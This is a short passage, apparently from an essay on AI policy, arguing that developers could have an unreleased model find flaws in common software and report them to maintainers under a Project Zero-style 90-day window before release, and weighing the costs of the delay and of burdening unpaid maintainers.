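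Preparing defenses before a model's release would be most practical for hacking. If a developer found that its unreleased model could discover many unknown flaws in common software, it could report them and give maintainers 90 days to respond, as Project Zero does. Maintainers could then patch the software, and its users would have a reason to install the patches. But the developer would have to test the model thoroughly and delay its release by about as long as the best open-weight model currently lags behind the best closed models. Many of the reports would also go to unpaid maintainers who work alone, so the developer might have to include fixes or money.
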